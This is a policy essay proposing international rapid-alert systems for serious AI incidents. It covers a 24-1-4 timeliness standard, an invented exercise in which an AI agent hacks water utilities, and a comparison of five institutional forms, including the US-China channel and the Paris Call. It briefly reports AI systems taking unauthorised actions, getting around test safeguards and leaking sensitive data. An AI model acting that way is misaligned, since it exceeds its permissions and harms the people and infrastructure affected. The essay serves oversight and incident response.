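Public health has a simple standard, the 7-1-7 target, for judging whether warnings lead to action. Health workers should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible authority within one day of detecting it, and complete the early response within another seven days. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* traces the target to a July 2021 proposal and explains that the early response consists of seven defined actions, including an initial investigation and an analysis of how the disease is spreading.

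Thailand tried the target in 2024 and extended it to the whole country in 2025. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* assessed 1,435 events there. Detection was on time for 85% of them, notification for 73% and response for 83%, but only 50% met all three limits. That is close to the roughly 52% expected if the steps failed independently (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83). For dangerous communicable diseases, notification was on time in 95% of events and response in 99%, but detection in only 71%. None of the hotel outbreaks met the full target.

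An earlier study of five countries, *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, found a weaker response. The median times were six days to detect an event, less than a day to notify and eight days to complete the early response, so at least half of the events missed the seven-day response limit. Delays were most common at local level, including in clinics, and a check of national contact points alone would not reveal these local delays.

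### An AI equivalent

Seven days is far too long for an AI system that attacks computers. If an attack begins with one victim and the number doubles every three hours, there will be 256 victims after a day. A possible AI equivalent is 24-1-4: detect the event within 24 hours of its start, notify the national contact point within one hour of detection, and take the first protective action in every affected country within four hours of that notice. US nuclear plants already have a one-hour limit for reporting their most serious events. Even detection within 24 hours would be too slow for an attack that doubles every three hours, and only automatic blocking would help much.

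The UK institute's test in July 2026 would have failed this standard at detection, because staff took about three days to notice the unauthorised actions. They then stopped the tests within an hour, so more monitoring would have helped much more than a faster shutdown.

Timing has to start from a different point for a precursor signal. A dangerous ability has no obvious onset, so the office could count from when the developer first recorded the test result and measure how long the developer took to recognise the danger and report it.

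An office could be very fast by forwarding every rumour, so it should also publish the share of its alerts that it later confirmed. A share near 100% would suggest that the office was waiting too long for proof. The number of serious events it missed is the most important figure and the hardest to obtain. To estimate it, the office could search victims' records and news reports afterwards for events it had never heard of, and plant realistic test signals among its incoming reports. Ten test signals would be too few, because an office that catches only 70% of such signals on average would still have about a 15% chance of catching nine or more.

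### An exercise that fails

In this invented exercise, a developer in country A has a model running in a data centre in country B. At midnight, an agent based on the model breaks into two water utilities in country C. Under the organisers' rules, the number of affected utilities doubles every three hours until the utilities switch their pumps to manual control. The organisers use the 24-1-4 limits and give each contact point 30 minutes to pass on or acknowledge an alert.

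| Time | What happens | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | The agent enters 2 utilities in C | | The clock starts |
| 05:00 | The developer confirms that its agent is responsible | 24:00 | Met |
| 05:40 | The developer calls A's contact point | 06:00 | Met |
| 06:00 | A's officer has called back to check, and alerts B and C | 06:10 | Met |
| 06:30 | B has acknowledged the alert, but nobody in C answers | 06:30 | **C fails** |
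| 07:00 | The cloud company in B isolates the agent's machines, but copies elsewhere keep running | 09:40 | Met |
| 11:00 | An officer in C reads the backup email | | 4.5 hours late |
| 15:00 | C's officer finds an official with authority over water, and the utilities switch to manual control | 09:40 | **C fails** |

By 15:00 the agent has reached 64 utilities. It would have reached about 19 if C had met the 09:40 limit. The first action in any country came 80 minutes after the developer's call, so the exercise looks successful if the organisers record only that action. The four-hour limit therefore has to apply to each affected country separately.

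C has two faults: an out-of-date telephone number and no official with clear authority over water utilities. If C had corrected only the number, the utilities would have switched to manual control earlier, at 10:30, with about 23 affected. If C had only named the official in advance, so that the utilities could act an hour after the officer read the email, they would have switched at 12:00, with 32 affected. With both corrections, they would have switched at 07:30, with about 11 affected. A contact check would have found the wrong number, but C would have needed at least a tabletop exercise to discover that nobody knew who could give the order.

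## Choosing who runs the system and which countries join

Country C missed the alert in the invented exercise partly because its telephone number was out of date. Somebody has to keep the list of numbers, test them at night and decide which countries belong on it. Governments could give this job to one of five kinds of organisation:

- **A two-country channel.** Two governments agree to warn each other, as the United States and China plan to do.
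- **A group of willing states and companies.** Members exchange warnings without a treaty. The Paris Call could grow into such a group.
- **A federation of AI security institutes.** The institutes' existing network, which works on testing methods, would also carry urgent warnings.
- **A unit in an existing international body.** The United Nations or the OECD, for example, would add an alert office.
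- **A new treaty agency.** Governments would create a body for AI with legal powers of its own.

### One theft, five routes

Suppose an American developer that has signed the Paris Call discovers early on a Sunday that criminals have copied the weights of an unreleased model. The model can write working attacks on hospital software. Cloud companies need to search their machines for copies, and hospitals around the world, including in China and Kenya, need to protect their networks.

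| Form | Who could hear within an hour | Who might hear late or never | Who could check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-country channel | The Chinese government, if US officials decide to tell it | Kenya and every other country | Nobody outside the United States |
| Willing states and companies | The governments and companies that signed | China, Kenya, Amazon and Google | Members' institutes, if the developer cooperates |
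| Federation of institutes | Ten members, including Kenya | China, and hospitals whose institute has no link to them | Institutes that have already tested the model |
| Unit in the United Nations | Contact points in almost every country | Companies, which are not members | Nobody, until the unit finds testers |
| Treaty agency | Every member | Any country that refused to join | The agency's own inspectors |

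US officials might hesitate to use the two-country channel because an alert could prompt Chinese intelligence to look for the stolen copy. They could reduce that risk by telling China only how hospitals should protect themselves. Connecting ten countries directly to one another would also take 45 separate channels, compared with ten if each country connected to a shared office.

If the Paris Call's voluntary members ran the system, the developer would have to contact Amazon and Google some other way. Of the three largest cloud companies, only Microsoft has signed. If an existing body ran the system, its membership would matter just as much. An alert office at the OECD, for example, would need a special arrangement to reach China and Kenya, which are not members. A treaty agency could require the developer to report, but only if the United States had joined.

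### The US-China channel so far

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a team of American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans wanted to manage specific risks, while China saw the talks mostly as a way to stabilise relations, as it had seen talks on climate. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US government changed, mainly because of how the Americans had staffed them, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

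The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to revisit those controls.

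Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments then announced that they would set up the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the two announcements, which use different terms for what the channel covers. The American text, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

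The difference is harmless if "super intelligence" is just Trump's name for AI. But the term usually means AI far more capable than people, and an official who read it that way could argue that a break-in by today's agents did not qualify.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which would add a second line. Both lines would cover an AI agent that got into a military network, so officials would need to know in advance which one to use.

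*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that a week after the summit, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process and said he thought Beijing would agree to it. This suggests that the leaders had accepted the idea of a channel but not a procedure. The talks had covered out-of-control AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent also said the Chinese were shaken when Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is only the American account of Chinese thinking, but it points to a shared interest, since a model can harm the government of the country that built it.

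Bessent returned to the subject in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that Bessent gave no start date for the channel or details of how officials would handle alerts. It describes the channel as covering serious incidents that involve each country's own models. On that wording, neither country would have to tell the other about an incident with a French model, even if its own experts had discovered it.

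Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and added little. Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but China's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails without explaining what they are. Until either government publishes the guardrails, that report is weak evidence of a new agreement.

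The channel therefore still lacks a start date, a definition of "serious", a named office at each end and a time limit for replying. It is also unclear whether a recipient may pass an alert to a third country. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Some specialists still think the channel is worth having. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that results would probably be limited, but that a line for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

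### When nobody answers the hotline

The best-known hotline opened in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that messages between Moscow and Washington could take hours to arrive. It used a teleprinter rather than a telephone so that each side would have a written text to translate carefully. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, the United States used it to tell Moscow that aircraft from the American fleet were flying to help the USS Liberty, an American ship that Israel had attacked, and were not joining the war.

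The hotline gave the two governments a way to talk, and a separate 1971 agreement set out when they should use it. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. An AI agreement could use almost the same wording, since governments may not know at first whether an AI-run attack is an accident, a crime or an act of state.

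In 1988 the two countries also opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices that exchanged routine notices about missile launches and inspections. The offices kept working after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. When Russia suspended its last major nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would still give notice of missile launches. Both countries had reason to keep giving notice, because an unannounced launch can look like an attack.

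Hotlines between the United States and China have a worse record. The two presidents got a direct line in 1998, but when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, US officials struggled for hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing. The two defence ministries agreed on their own line in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take the US defence secretary's call.

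China has also cut off talks to show displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several military dialogues and the climate talks. Geopolitechs suggests that Chinese officials see AI talks as serving the same purpose as the climate talks. If so, the AI talks could be among the first that China suspends in the next dispute.

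The two governments could make this less likely by connecting duty officers instead of ministers. A duty officer can acknowledge a warning without appearing to make a political concession. Weekly test messages and notices of planned exercises would give both sides a reason to keep the line staffed. The agreement should also state that the channel stays open when the wider AI dialogue stops.

### The Paris Call

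French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video on 9 November 2026. Signatories of the resulting declaration promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accept responsibility according to their role, and commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning.

The third commitment calls rapid alert systems "essential" for preventing risks from cascading, but in the next paragraph the signatories only recognise the value of improving existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring" whether some new form of cooperation would be useful and what it should cover. They have not agreed to build a new system for sending alerts.

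The text does cover all the routes a warning might take: between companies and governments, among governments, and among companies. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and results. This would help with checking alerts, because an institute that received an alert about a model could start from earlier tests of it.

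Governments have published versions of the joint declaration on the Paris call that differ in wording and signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that the declaration was still open to endorsements.

| | Canada's version | The Netherlands' version |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
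| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs | The same companies without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri | None listed |
| Where results are urgent | Transparency, incident reporting and risk management | The same three, and verification |

The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), also includes the word "verification". This addition is welcome because governments will not keep acting on alerts that nobody can check, but the declaration does not specify who would verify what. The Government of the Netherlands does not explain why its list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

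The countries and companies that stayed out matter more than these differences. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. The signatories include two of the three leading American developers but none of the leading Chinese ones.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, fairly criticized the declaration as weak. The text sets no penalties, no shared limits on risk, and no deadline for signatories to have an alert system. Shared limits would matter less for alerts than for regulation, because two countries can warn each other about a stolen model without agreeing on which models are too dangerous to release. The lack of a deadline is a bigger problem, because it means nobody can show that the signatories have broken their promise to set up early warning.

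### The Call for Control and its follow-up

The Paris declaration refers to an earlier statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued on 21 September. Norway and Finland led it, and the other countries included Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around test safeguards and entered real computer systems.

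The statement calls on governments and regional organisations to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also calls on UN members to build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Convening states in this way resembles an alert, but is much slower than a phone call. The statement mentions "qualified evaluators" and "trusted evaluation", but it does not give any class of trusted entities the right to raise an alarm.

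Five of the nine governments in the Dutch list of Paris signatories also joined the Call for Control. In total, 24 countries support at least one of the two texts, enough for a useful network if even half of them named a contact point. Singapore proposed its pilot at the online leaders' meeting of 28 October, after which Finland and Norway announced expert talks. Those talks could turn the two statements into a procedure, but so far the experts have no public deadline.

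### What the UN, the G7 and the OECD could offer

The United Nations has the widest membership. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance system, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026). The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI. An advisory body had suggested in 2024 that such a panel publish special reports when new risks emerge.

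Those reports could help governments understand a new danger, but they would take weeks or months. The UN has bodies that work faster. WHO receives outbreak notices at any hour, and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, has both the United States and China as members. An AI unit at either agency would inherit its contacts and rules on diplomatic immunity, but would have to hire people who understand frontier models. It might also inherit the agency's political disputes, such as the one that led the United States to leave WHO.

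The G7 group of large advanced economies has worked mainly on voluntary standards. Its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct asks developers to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents, and the OECD collects companies' accounts of how they follow the code. In 2025, the OECD published a common format for AI incident reports with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory fields are a sensible start for a standard alert form, since a duty officer could not fill in all 29 during an attack.

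Since 2018, G7 members have exchanged information about foreign interference in democracies through the Rapid Response Mechanism, which a permanent team in Canada's foreign ministry coordinates. An AI alert system could begin the same way, with one government lending a few staff. But China is not in the G7, and its government would probably be suspicious of warnings from a group of rivals.

### What the governments want

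Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposes global regulation that could control or stifle AI, EconoTimes reports. The administration fears that the country would lose its lead under such rules. It also has a reasonable argument that rules negotiated by nearly 200 governments could be out of date before they took effect. Rivals might also use the rules to hold American companies back. Bessent said in October that responsibility lies with the people at the laboratories and that the government's reviews of models are voluntary, Brown reports.

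This position rules out a strong treaty agency for now, but it still allows a warning system. The United States proposed the channel with China, and its testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the institutes' network. A duty to tell others about a stolen model would not limit what anyone may build.

China has argued for broader cooperation. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes. China's 2025 action plan had already proposed that countries share information about AI threats and develop emergency responses. That year China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning again called for international cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

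These proposals make it harder to claim that China would refuse any alert system. They also serve China's interests, because rules that treat all countries equally would weaken the case for American chip controls. China has not yet signed the Paris Call, and foreign governments know little about how Chinese developers report dangers to the state. China could address some of these doubts with little effort by naming a contact point that replies to messages from any country.

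Countries without a leading developer worry instead that they could be attacked by a foreign model and be the last to learn of the danger. A channel between the United States and China would help a country such as Kenya only if one of the two governments decided to pass the warning on. The Call for Control insists that countries in all regions should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and that safety measures should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

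The larger powers have selfish reasons to include these countries, since criminals can run a stolen model on servers anywhere and a hospital in Kenya may notice an attack before an American company does. But a country that expects no warnings in return has little reason to send any, and after South Africa faced travel bans for reporting Omicron, it may expect to be penalized for sending one. Membership should therefore come with practical benefits, such as help in checking an attack and early access to software updates.

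### Does agreement have to wait for a disaster?

Some people expect governments to agree on an alert system only after a catastrophe, and history partly supports them. The US-Soviet hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, the nuclear notification treaty followed Chernobyl, and the current health regulations followed SARS. Before each crisis, officials could assume that the existing arrangements were good enough. A system also requires governments to spend money and give up some secrecy immediately, while they don't see its benefits until an emergency.

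Governments have sometimes acted without a disaster. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents did not follow a nuclear detonation, and governments issued the Call for Control after AI incidents that had caused no known serious harm. When a disaster did come first, earlier preparation helped. Governments could adopt the nuclear treaty within five months of Chernobyl in 1986 partly because they already had guidelines to start from. A crisis may create the political will for an agreement, but officials will still need a draft, a list of contacts and some experience of working together.

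*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Waiting would be especially risky with AI, because the first disaster might be one that an alert could have prevented. The disaster might also push the two countries apart if each blamed the other for it.

### Comparing the five forms

| Form | Speed | Coverage of leading developers | Ability to verify | Legal force | Survival in a political quarrel |
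|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-country channel | Minutes, if somebody answers | High for the United States and China | Low | A political promise so far | Poor in past US-China disputes; better between Washington and Moscow |
| Willing states and companies | An hour or less | Partial; no Google, Meta or Chinese developer yet | Medium | None | Good, since the rest can continue if one leaves |
| Federation of institutes | Hours, unless the institutes staff a night desk | Good for American developers, poor for Chinese ones | High | Little | Fairly good, but each institute answers to its government |
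| Unit in an existing body | Hours | Wide, but only through governments | Low at first | Depends on the host's rules | Mixed, since members can leave or stop paying |
| Treaty agency | Fast once it exists, but it takes years to create | Complete only if the United States and China join | High, if it may inspect | Strong | Fairly good, though members can withdraw |

No institutional form does well on every criterion. The treaty agency looks best in principle, but it would offer no protection while governments negotiated it. Even with strong American support, the IAEA opened three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and frontier models change completely in less time.

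A combination is more promising. The willing governments and companies could run the contact list and send the messages, and the institutes could check the technical claims. The US-China channel would stay separate, because neither country is likely to let a third party manage it, but its officers could agree to forward simple precautions in both directions. If this worked, governments could later write the procedure into a treaty.

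If several bodies run the system, each could assume that another had sent the warning, as might happen with the developers' overlapping exchanges. One office therefore has to be responsible for confirming that every affected country has replied, even when the warning went through another channel.

### How a small pilot could grow

A pilot could start with five or six governments and the companies that have signed the Paris Call. Staffing a desk at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, which means at least five full-time staff, allowing for holidays and illness. Three governments could share the work, with offices in London, Vancouver and Singapore each covering roughly eight hours during their own working day. Each office would need only two or three people.

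The work could proceed in stages:

1. **Months 1 to 3: contacts.** Members exchange duty numbers and call one another without warning. They share no secrets, so even cautious governments can take part.
2. **Months 4 to 6: old cases.** Members fill in a short alert form for the incidents of summer 2026 and compare how they would have graded them.
3. **Months 7 to 12: live alerts.** Members warn one another about a short list of events, such as stolen weights and unauthorised attacks on outsiders. They may send other warnings if they wish.
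4. **After a year: results and new members.** The office publishes its response times and false alarms. Any country that has answered its test calls for three months may join.

The entry rule in the last stage depends on conduct rather than alliances, so China could qualify, and so could a small country with one capable duty officer. Members would not have to show a new participant their most sensitive evidence, because the sender of each alert would still choose who reads the details.

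Financial crime agencies built a large network without a treaty. In 1995, a small group of national units that investigate money laundering met at the Egmont Palace in Brussels and began to cooperate. The Egmont Group now has more than 170 members, which exchange information over a secure network. Most of them already had legal powers to collect reports from banks, an advantage that AI institutes lack. AI institutes that depend on voluntary access would have less to exchange, so members of an AI network would also need reporting laws at home.

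The US government could stop the pilot more easily than anyone else, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American and the pilot would lose its most valuable reporters if it told them not to send warnings abroad. The organisers should invite CAISI from the start, even if the United States never signs the Paris Call, and ask for a standing export licence for the alert form.

A leak could do almost as much damage. If an early alert reached the press with a developer's name in it, other companies' lawyers would advise against sending the next one. The first live alerts should contain little more than a precaution to take, to limit the harm from a leak while members learn whether they can trust one another.

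The pilot might also lapse if a year passes without a serious incident, because a finance ministry could conclude that the desk was unnecessary. Regular test calls and published response times would help the office justify its budget. A change of government could still end the pilot, as happened to the Geneva talks, so members should assign the work to permanent staff in an existing duty office rather than to a political adviser.
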